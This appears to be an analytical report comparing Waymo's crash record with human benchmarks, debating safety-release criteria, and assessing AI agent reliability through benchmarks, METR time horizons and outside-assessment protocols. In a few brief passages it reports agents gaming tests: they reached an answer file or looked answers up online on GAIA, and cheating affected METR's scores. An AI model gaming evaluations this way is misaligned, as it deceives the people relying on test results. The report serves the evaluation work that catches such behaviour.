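Waymo's Safety Impact hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes, Waymo and expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
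|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 and 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 and 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 and 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's percentages. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts and treat the human benchmark as known. The count of three could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in the most serious category if it can't get the police report in time.

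Results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but average drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the 8.6 million miles it has driven there. A fleet no better than average would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

The latest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo cites for its methods includes data only up to 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the paper's results as 85% fewer serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

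The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With only 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 60% to 76%.

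Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varies by city. Collision Repair Mag puts it 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because it covers only 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have about two such crashes. The San Francisco figure is more puzzling, because Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for where in the city its cars drive.

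### How the benchmark moves the result

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police crash records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. The benchmark differs greatly between cities, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the San Francisco benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one.

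Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that were not reported to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The lower figure is outside the confidence interval in the table because that interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo concedes that the national estimate may not fit its cities. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those two comparisons probably understate its advantage.

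Both sides of the comparison also have to use the same unit. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so a company that counts each of its own vehicles in a crash has to count each human-driven vehicle too. If Waymo had counted crashes instead of vehicles for human drivers, its human benchmark would have been about 44% too low, and its 82% reduction in injury crashes would have looked like 68%.

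The IIHS result depends on judging which crashes people would report. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar rule. The model counted 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, it would be 79 instead of 64, and the reduction would be about 61%.

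The choice of which human drivers to compare against is harder to test. Jacobs objects in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the comparison is with average drivers instead of sober, attentive ones. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. Calculating a crash rate for Britain's "careful and competent" driver would be difficult for the same reason.

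The average car is also older than a Waymo. Koopman and Widen warn of a "risk subsidy", in which new safety equipment such as automatic emergency braking hides the harm done by a poor computer driver. To account for this, an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims in that comparison, down from 92%, and 86% fewer property claims, down from 88%. Newer equipment therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

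Empty cars explain more of the difference in injuries. Jang found that nobody was inside the car in 52% of driverless crashes. Among 167 driverless crashes of comparable severity, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the robotaxi had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having nobody inside prevents injuries, but it isn't evidence of how well the car drives. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbag deployments, which happen whether or not the car is empty, show a similar reduction.

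The reduction is still more than 60% under each of these alternatives, so the finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile is fairly secure. It applies to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general. IIHS also found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. It could not calculate crash rates for either company because it had no mileage for them, and a company with a poor rate has little reason to volunteer its mileage.

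The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026. This keeps the average fairly current, but a fault in the newest version could go unnoticed among the older miles.

### Is there enough mileage to compare deaths?

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to make a statistical claim about deaths, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries. Koopman and Widen put the American average at about one death per 74 million miles, which would mean three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo's three serious crashes could include anywhere from zero to three fatal ones.

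If none of the fleet's crashes was fatal, a fleet no safer than average would have had about a 3% chance of doing as well, which would be fair evidence of an improvement. That chance rises to 12% with one fatal crash and about 50% with three. These figures are rough because the national average includes freeways and country roads. The fleet has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, which is enough only if there have been no deaths.

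Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, though not certain. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but such simulations include only crashes that people have caused, so they can't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that a human driver wouldn't.

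### Twelve criteria before release

Waymo separates its crash record, which comes only after release, from the decision that new software is "safe enough", for which it uses the absence of unreasonable risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already called for weighing all the available evidence instead of any single factor. In January 2026, Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, from Waymo's safety team, proposed 12 criteria:

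- **Engineering:** system safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, and risk management
- **Driving:** collision avoidance tests, compliance with the rules of the road, interactions with vulnerable road users, and impeded progress
- **Expected harm:** predicted collision risk, assessment of high-severity events, and a conservative estimate of severity
- **After release:** field safety

Several of these cover dangers that a crash rate misses. A car that stops in front of a fire station may cause deaths without hitting anyone, and a fleet that is easy to hack can have a low crash rate until someone attacks it. The severity criteria matter because a new version could reduce common crashes while adding a rare, deadly type.

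Even with these criteria, the comparison with people is still necessary. Koopman objects in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that regulators usually apply "unreasonable risk" to one identifiable defect at a time. A fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might have no such defect, yet it would make the roads more dangerous if it replaced most other drivers.

### When a lower total is not enough

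Koopman and Widen accept positive risk balance as a necessary condition but add five others. Their first concern is risk transfer. If automated cars halved road deaths but everyone they killed was a child getting on or off a school bus, few people would accept the outcome. Risk can shift in the same way at the refund desk. If the AI system cut errors from 200 a month to 120, but errors on claims from people writing in a second language rose from 20 to 60, the desk would pass a test based on total errors even though errors for that group had tripled.

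Waymo's figures don't show this pattern for the groups it reports. Compared with its benchmark, its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. But the broad "pedestrians" category could hide worse results for children or wheelchair users, and crashes involving them may be too rare to compare.

Negligence is a separate objection because courts judge what happened in a particular crash. Saving a thousand lives does not entitle a person to kill someone through recklessness, and Koopman and Widen want the same rule for computer drivers. The main example in Koopman's *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* is a Cruise robotaxi that ran over a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her along the street as it tried to pull over. A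 human driving in the robotaxi's place might also have hit her, but would have known that someone was under the car.

Koopman and Widen also worry that companies will excuse crashes by blaming others. They describe a fleet that is never legally at fault but brakes so abruptly that other drivers hit it from behind twice as often as they hit human drivers. They want automated vehicles to have both fewer at-fault crashes and fewer total crashes than human drivers. Waymo seems to meet this standard. Smart Cities Dive reports that, in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183) because other kinds have fallen further.

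A third condition is that developers follow the industry's own safety standards, as companies in other life-critical industries generally do. American law doesn't require carmakers to do this. Following a standard can't prove a car will crash less, but it makes engineers look for faults before they appear in crash data.

One such fault is a common cause that affects every car at once. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, whereas a bad update or a power cut that disables traffic lights can confuse hundreds of robotaxis on the same day. The confidence intervals in Waymo's table assume that crashes are independent, so they don't account for this risk. Koopman and Widen therefore doubt forecasts of future deaths that rely on a good record so far. Their fourth condition, that regulators look at each dangerous behaviour as well as the total, would at least let them act on a known fault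 before it affects the average.

The last condition covers ethics and fairness. For example, a company might test prototypes in a poor district, where courts are likely to award injured people less compensation. A citywide crash rate wouldn't show that the company had chosen to put the risk on people in that district.

Koopman later recast these conditions as separate constraints, each with its own minimum. A car that fails one can't make up for it by doing better on another. Misdirected payments at the refund desk have their own limit for the same reason.

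### The cost of waiting

The main objection to adding conditions is that each one may delay cars that already prevent injuries. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) describes a 2017 RAND model in which releasing cars somewhat better than human drivers saved more lives over thirty years than waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% better. When its fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that the fleet prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of American state road safety officials, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

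The reply is strong when the safety benefit is established, as it is for Waymo's injury crashes. It is much weaker for a new company without a safety record, because the lives its cars would save are only a forecast. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after Uber's test cars had driven far fewer miles than human drivers average per death. People on the road today bear that kind of risk so that later road users may benefit, and nobody asks for their consent.

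Some conditions also take little time. Suppose Waymo had to stop its whole fleet for two weeks to correct how its cars behave around school buses. If human drivers took over all of its trips, there would be about two more serious crashes, by Waymo's own estimate. That harm could exceed the danger from the fault. But a regulator could instead keep the cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day, which would do far less harm.

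The benefit also depends on which trips the taxis replace. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, the fleet reduces the total number of injury crashes if more than 18% of its miles replace average driving. It could increase the total if nearly all its miles were driven empty or on trips that people would otherwise have made by bus or not at all. Koopman therefore prefers deaths per person to deaths per mile as a measure of the whole transport system.

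Both sides have a point. The harm caused by delay is a good reason not to demand perfection, or proof of fewer deaths, before allowing a fleet that has clearly reduced injuries, but it doesn't justify leaving a known, correctable fault in place. Koopman himself says that once a car is no worse than human drivers on average, its deployment shouldn't wait for a better average.

### Ten times safer

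Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of people injured or bereaved in crashes, wants a much larger margin. In June 2026 it proposed the Gain and Guard Rule in a framework called *Safety First, Always*. Before full commercial release, a system would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average (the gain) and no worse than them in any operating domain (the guard). A company below this level could still run supervised pilots, for which the framework gives example thresholds of two and four times safer.

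A large margin has some support. Koopman and Widen cite a survey which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. A large margin also leaves room for errors in the benchmark. In Pennsylvania, for instance, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest.

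Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the framework and endorses it, argues that requiring a system to be ten times safer is not too demanding because Waymo has already reached that level. Waymo has done so only for serious injuries, while the rule applies to deaths, injuries and crashes. Ten times safer means a 90% reduction. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes makes it about 19 times safer, but its 82% reduction in injury crashes makes it only about 5.6 times safer, and the IIHS figure only about 3 times. On those numbers, the safest fleet with a public record would qualify for a pilot but not for full release. The RAND objection therefore has some force against this rule, although the pilots would preserve part of the benefit.

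The review's main criticism of the guard is that deaths are too rare to show whether a system is worse than people in one small domain or merely unlucky. At the national rate of one death per 74 million miles, the 3/*n* rule means a company would need in each domain about 222 million miles without a death. Even if the test used serious injuries instead, the company would need about 14 million miles in Atlanta without one, and Waymo has driven 8.6 million there. The problem gets worse as regulators divide domains more finely, which they would do to find hidden harm.

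Changing Lanes proposes judging each domain by more frequent events, such as injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal driving. It also proposes that regulators agree on the domains and minimum sample sizes in advance. This would make the guard usable, though a system could do well on minor crashes in a domain and still have a rare, deadly fault there. Counting illegal driving helps with this, because violations such as passing a stopped school bus reveal a danger before a child is hit.

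### What carries over to other work

The retailer can use much of this method. Its matched claims and separate limit for severe errors already correspond to Waymo's matched streets and severity categories. It should also check whether any group of customers does worse even when the overall result improves. If it doesn't know how many cases the AI and the human staff each handled, it can still compare the mix of errors, as Jang did for companies that publish no mileage. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This kind of comparison can show how a system's failures differ from people's, but it can't show whether the system fails less often.

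The human record is much harder to reproduce. IIHS had 900,509 police-reported crashes over 222 billion human miles, so almost all the statistical uncertainty came from Waymo's 64 crashes. The retailer's audit found 20 staff errors in 1,000 cases, so the staff's error rate is uncertain by a factor of more than two. Federal rules also require companies to report driverless crashes, and a crash that opens an airbag is hard to miss. No authority collects reports of wrongly paid refunds, and a customer who receives one may never mention it.

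Most offices and clinics, like refund desks, lack the kind of failure records that exist for human drivers. If they want a human baseline, they have to record failures while people still do the work.

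## How reliable are current AI agents by these standards?

No AI agent doing office work has a public record like Waymo's, which includes the amount of driving, the reported failures and a human baseline. The evidence on agents comes mainly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and from AI companies' measurements of their own research. Most of the success rates in this evidence are between 20% and 80%, while the refund desk has to get at least 97.5% of its claims right.

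### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA, one of their two benchmarks, has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys.

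Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was, and they had a language model look for broken rules.

These tests produce twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table shows the scores of the most accurate agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public leaderboard. This agent gets 80% of tasks right.

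| Dimension | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time | 0.85 |
| | Same types of action | 0.79 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.63 |
| | Same cost and effort | 0.74 |
| Robustness | Tool failures | 1.00 |
| | Changed data formats | 1.00 |
| | Reworded instructions | 0.90 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.80 |
| | Discrimination | 0.54 |
| | Both combined (Brier score) | 0.81 |
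| Safety | Tasks without a broken rule | 0.99 |
| | Mildness of the harm when a rule is broken | 0.88 |

The discrimination score is the most worrying for unattended work. In random pairs of one task the agent got right and one it got wrong, the agent was more confident about the right one only 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. If a retailer had clerks check the fifth of cases the agent was least confident about, they would probably catch little more than a fifth of its errors.

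The safety scores look much better, but a score of 0.99 means the agent breaks a rule on about 1% of tasks, which would be about 100 cases a month at the refund desk. The overall safety score, which also accounts for the severity of the harm, rounds to 1.00 for this agent. Across all models, the most common violation on τ-bench is charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most violations are less serious than sending money to a stranger, but the retailer allows only two payments to strangers a month.

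Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. If an agent succeeds on one task in all five runs, on another in four, and on a third in three, the tasks score 1, 0.36 and 0.04, and the average is 0.47. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The researchers corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake. Using only five runs still overstates consistency somewhat. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but it will score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and chance often makes the split more uneven.

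Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Reliability rose less than accuracy partly because most models already score close to 1 for coping with tool failures and changed formats, so those parts of the score have little room to rise. The separate metrics are more informative than the overall score. Calibration has improved noticeably and violations have become rarer, but outcome consistency remains modest, and on GAIA the confidence of some of the newest models separates successes from failures less well than that of older ones. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

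The tracker's newest models include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The tracker doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in September and November 2026 according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The trend may have changed with those models.

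The study also has too few tasks to support a strict reliability claim. An agent that never failed the 26 airline tasks could still have a failure rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and a different scaffold might change the results. They also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

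Faults in the test setup can raise or lower scores. When the researchers checked their scaffold for GAIA, they found that agents could reach a file containing the answers, and that some had looked the answers up on public websites. Every task involving an Excel file had also failed because a software component was missing. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. A retailer could make either kind of mistake in its own test, by leaving a clerk's decision in the claim file or by giving the agent a broken tool.

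### Eight successes in a row

τ-bench proposed another measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. A programmer who can try eight solutions and keep the one that works may care about pass@8. When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to choose, so pass@8 is a poor guide to the results customers would get.

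Agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. Each agent in this table succeeds on 90% of attempts.

| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks and solves the rest half the time | 99.9% | 80% |
| Always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest | 90% | 90% |

If eight customers returned the same kettle with the same fault, the agent in the top row would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of deciding all eight claims correctly. A customer picked at random would have a 90% chance of a correct decision from any of the three agents, so pass^k measures equal treatment and can't replace the error rate.

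A low pass^8 can be easier to fix. If the top agent's mistakes are independent, the retailer could have it decide each claim three times and act on the majority decision, which would raise its success rate to 97.2%. This wouldn't help the bottom agent, because it would repeat the same mistake each time.

The tracker's scores show which description fits its most accurate agent better. Because (2*p* − 1)² equals 4*p*² − 4*p* + 1, averaging over tasks gives

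pass^2 = accuracy − (1 − outcome consistency) / 4.

This agent's pass^2, the chance that it solves a task on both of two attempts, is 0.80 − 0.15/4, or about 76%. Correcting for the small number of runs lowers it to about 75%. If every task were equally hard for the agent, pass^2 would be 64% (0.8²), and if it always solved the same tasks, pass^2 would be 80%. Most of its failures therefore seem to recur on the same tasks. Repeated attempts would probably remove only a minority of these failures, and the agent's confidence is a poor predictor of which tasks it will fail, so people would have to identify the difficult tasks from test results.

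### From hours to minutes

METR reports the time horizons of AI agents at 50% and 80% success. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found no robust 50% horizon because the result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

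An agent that fails on half its tasks, or on one in five, is far from meeting the refund desk's targets, but it should do better on shorter tasks. Horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80% fit a pattern in which doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. If that pattern held for very short tasks, the agent would reach 98% success on tasks of about 20 minutes (16 hours divided by 49). A refund clerk spends almost ten minutes on a claim. On tasks of that length, the agent would fail about 1% of the time, less often than the staff do.

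That figure is an extrapolation to a success rate far higher than METR can measure, and it comes from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A time horizon also counts all failures equally, so it can't be used to tell whether the agent meets the separate limit on misdirected payments. If 1 in 100 of the agent's failures were misdirected payments, the same share as among the staff, it would misdirect 1 payment in 10,000 cases, which is within the limit. If 1 in 10 were, it would misdirect 1 in 1,000, five times the limit.

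*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding disputed refunds is simpler than either task, but it also depends on judgement that software can't easily check.

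### Agents in AI research

OpenAI has published success rates for agents doing its researchers' everyday work. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that a human had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. The hours are estimates of how long a person would have taken. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

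An agent might have succeeded without an intervention, since a researcher may step in to save time or because the plan has changed. A human colleague would probably also ask a few questions during a day's work. But before a company withdraws its staff, it needs to know how often the agent succeeds when nobody steps in, and successes that staff helped to produce don't show that.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often agents succeed without help. The table also includes figures by type of work from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

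| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running trained models) | 25% |

The agents fail about one time in five even when monitoring training runs. TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, so some of the apparent successes may not be real.

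The improvement since March is large, but Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that part of it may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. At the success rates in the table, an agent given equal numbers of monitoring and launching tasks would succeed 57% of the time. If researchers learned to give it four monitoring tasks for every launch, its success rate would rise to about 70% without any improvement in the agent. An organisation can deliberately raise the success rate in the same way by restricting the operating domain to work the agent does well, but it then has to report the narrower domain along with the higher rate.

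These figures also lack a human baseline. Nobody has reported how often OpenAI's researchers complete a four-hour task correctly without help, and some of the tasks may have been impossible as requested. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This shows that they find the model useful, but not that it could work without them.

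Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time in real work. His estimate was about nine minutes for Google and, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes for OpenAI. METR's benchmark had put the length at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times the OpenAI estimate.

Part of that gap comes from how each side measures human time. METR's contractors were slower than experienced maintainers, taking 5 to 18 times as long on a few jobs, which could explain a 15-fold gap by itself. But OpenAI's data run to October, when newer models were available, and Naam calculates a 33-fold gap between OpenAI's results and the horizon predicted by METR's earlier trend. The 33-fold estimate is less certain than the two measurements behind the 15-fold gap because it extrapolates from a general index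 of AI capability.

The gap matters to the refund desk because, on a task of about ten minutes, the curve fitted to METR's results suggests that an agent would fail 1% of the time, while Google's figure suggests about 20%. Refund claims are neither benchmark problems nor AI research, so the true rate could be outside this range. The retailer therefore has to test the agent on its own refund claims.

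At Anthropic, too, agents have sped up research while people remain in charge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the benefit came from researchers using models as assistants, but METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

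Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls and interviews that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. But people still directed that work, so the estimate doesn't show how reliable the model would be unattended.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco shop with no human manager, also ran a trial at a café in Stockholm in 2026. In such trials, unlike in benchmarks, an agent's decisions affect real workers, customers and money. The hirings and the dismissal in San Francisco show that the agent had the authority to make these decisions, but they don't show whether it made them well. To judge that, someone would need to know how often human managers hire or dismiss the wrong person under similar conditions.

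Financial results are just as hard to interpret. If an AI-managed shop lost $10,000 in its first three months, a critic could call that a failure, and a supporter could reply that new shops often lose money. They couldn't settle the argument unless someone had stated beforehand how large a loss was acceptable. A profit would also be inconclusive, because a good location or publicity about the AI manager might bring in customers that an ordinary shop wouldn't get.

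A matched shop with a human manager, the same starting money and similar stock, rent and staff would provide a human baseline, but one pair of shops would be too small a sample. Suppose the difference in monthly profit between matched shops has a standard deviation of $4,000, and the company wants to show that shops run by AI make at most $2,000 a month less profit than shops run by humans. With 80% power and a one-sided 2.5% test, it would need about 32 pairs of shops if AI and human managers were equally good (7.85 × 4,000² / 2,000²).

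Few companies could afford such a trial. The owner of a single shop can still set a loss limit before opening, list the decisions the agent may make alone, and record every time a person steps in. The owner can then tell whether that shop stayed within its limits and how much help it needed, and can investigate any serious mistake without waiting for a second one.

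## What can an outside assessor confirm?

If the refund system passes its registered test, customers can rely only on the retailer's report of the result. The retailer supplied the claims, ran the software and paid the auditors, and it saves ten salaries if the system passes. An outside assessor, a body independent of both the developer and the operator, can run the test itself or check how the retailer ran it. The value of its confirmation depends on the assessment protocol, which sets out, before the work starts, who does what.

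### What a protocol settles

For the refund desk, a protocol could look like this.

| Decision | What the parties agree | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the cases | The assessor draws claims at random from the whole archive | The retailer leaves out awkward disputes |
| Who runs the system | The assessor, while the retailer's engineers stay away | Someone reruns claims that went badly |
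| Version and tools | The exact model, instructions, tools and checks that will go live | The supplier lends a stronger model for the test |
| Who grades | Auditors hired by the assessor, who can't see who made each decision | Graders favour the people who pay them |
| What the assessor may see | Every log, including those of abandoned runs | The retailer hands over only the tidy ones |
| What the assessor may publish | The result, pass or fail, within 30 days | The retailer hides a fail and hires another assessor |

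Hiding failed tests makes a pass much less reliable. A system that is worse than the staff by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of passing one test. If the retailer can try five assessors and hide the failures, the chance that at least one of them passes the system rises to about 12% (1 − 0.975⁵).

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models learn unfamiliar puzzles, publishes its answers to most of these questions. It chooses which models to test and runs them with open-source code. It publishes results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's release, and sponsors can't delay them. Its main test tasks must pass through the computers of the company under test, so it requires the company not to keep them. It still calls these tasks "semi-private" because some may leak over time.

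Even the format of the questions can change what a test is able to show. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three companies' safety reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers could not have seen this improvement from the scores in OpenAI's report.

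### METR's procedure

METR measures time horizons in roughly this order:

1. It gets access to the model and learns how it behaves. If the model's weights are public, METR looks for a hosting company that runs it correctly and won't keep the test data.
2. It chooses a scaffold using a small development set of tasks, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
3. It runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, or about 1,000 runs in all. Each run has a time limit and a limit on how much text the model may process.
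4. It restarts runs that broke and repairs faulty tasks.
5. It checks whether the model had enough room to work, and flags runs that may involve cheating.
6. Several reviewers settle the scores of the flagged runs, and METR then calculates the horizon.

The runs would take about a day if nothing broke, so the other steps take up most of the one to two weeks. Steps 4 and 6 involve judgement after results have started to arrive, so an assessor should log every repair and every changed score.

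METR publishes a horizon only when a model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. When it updated its list in May 2026, it had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A buyer can't treat a missing result as a pass or a fail.

The procedure grew out of METR's 2024 example protocol for detecting models that could do serious harm on their own. The protocol already had separate development and test tasks. It sorted tasks into levels, with tasks at each level four times as long as those at the level below, and added up each level's average success rate to get a score *L*. The horizon in hours was 4ᴸ / 60. A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and none above, would have *L* = 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

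Under the 2024 protocol, if the 95% confidence interval also included the danger threshold, the result was unclear, and the developer had to either treat the model as dangerous or repeat the tasks until the whole interval fell below the threshold, correcting for the repeated testing. The refund desk needs a similar default of keeping its clerks when the result is unclear. METR said that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. That reassurance soon stopped being useful, because in 2025 GPT-5 had a horizon of more than two hours by METR's newer formula.

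Some methods for testing whether a system is dangerous don't suit a test of reliability. The 2024 protocol called for someone to read every run that fell short of full marks and find out why. This makes sense when the worst mistake is to overlook an ability. At the refund desk, reviewers who read only those runs would excuse some failures but still count false successes, so they have to read the successful runs too. METR also adjusts the scaffold to get the best performance from a model, whereas the retailer's assessor has to test the scaffold that customers will deal with, even if a better one exists.

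### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A change of scaffold can make an enormous difference to a model's results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of results for the same model on the same semi-private games. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

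| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

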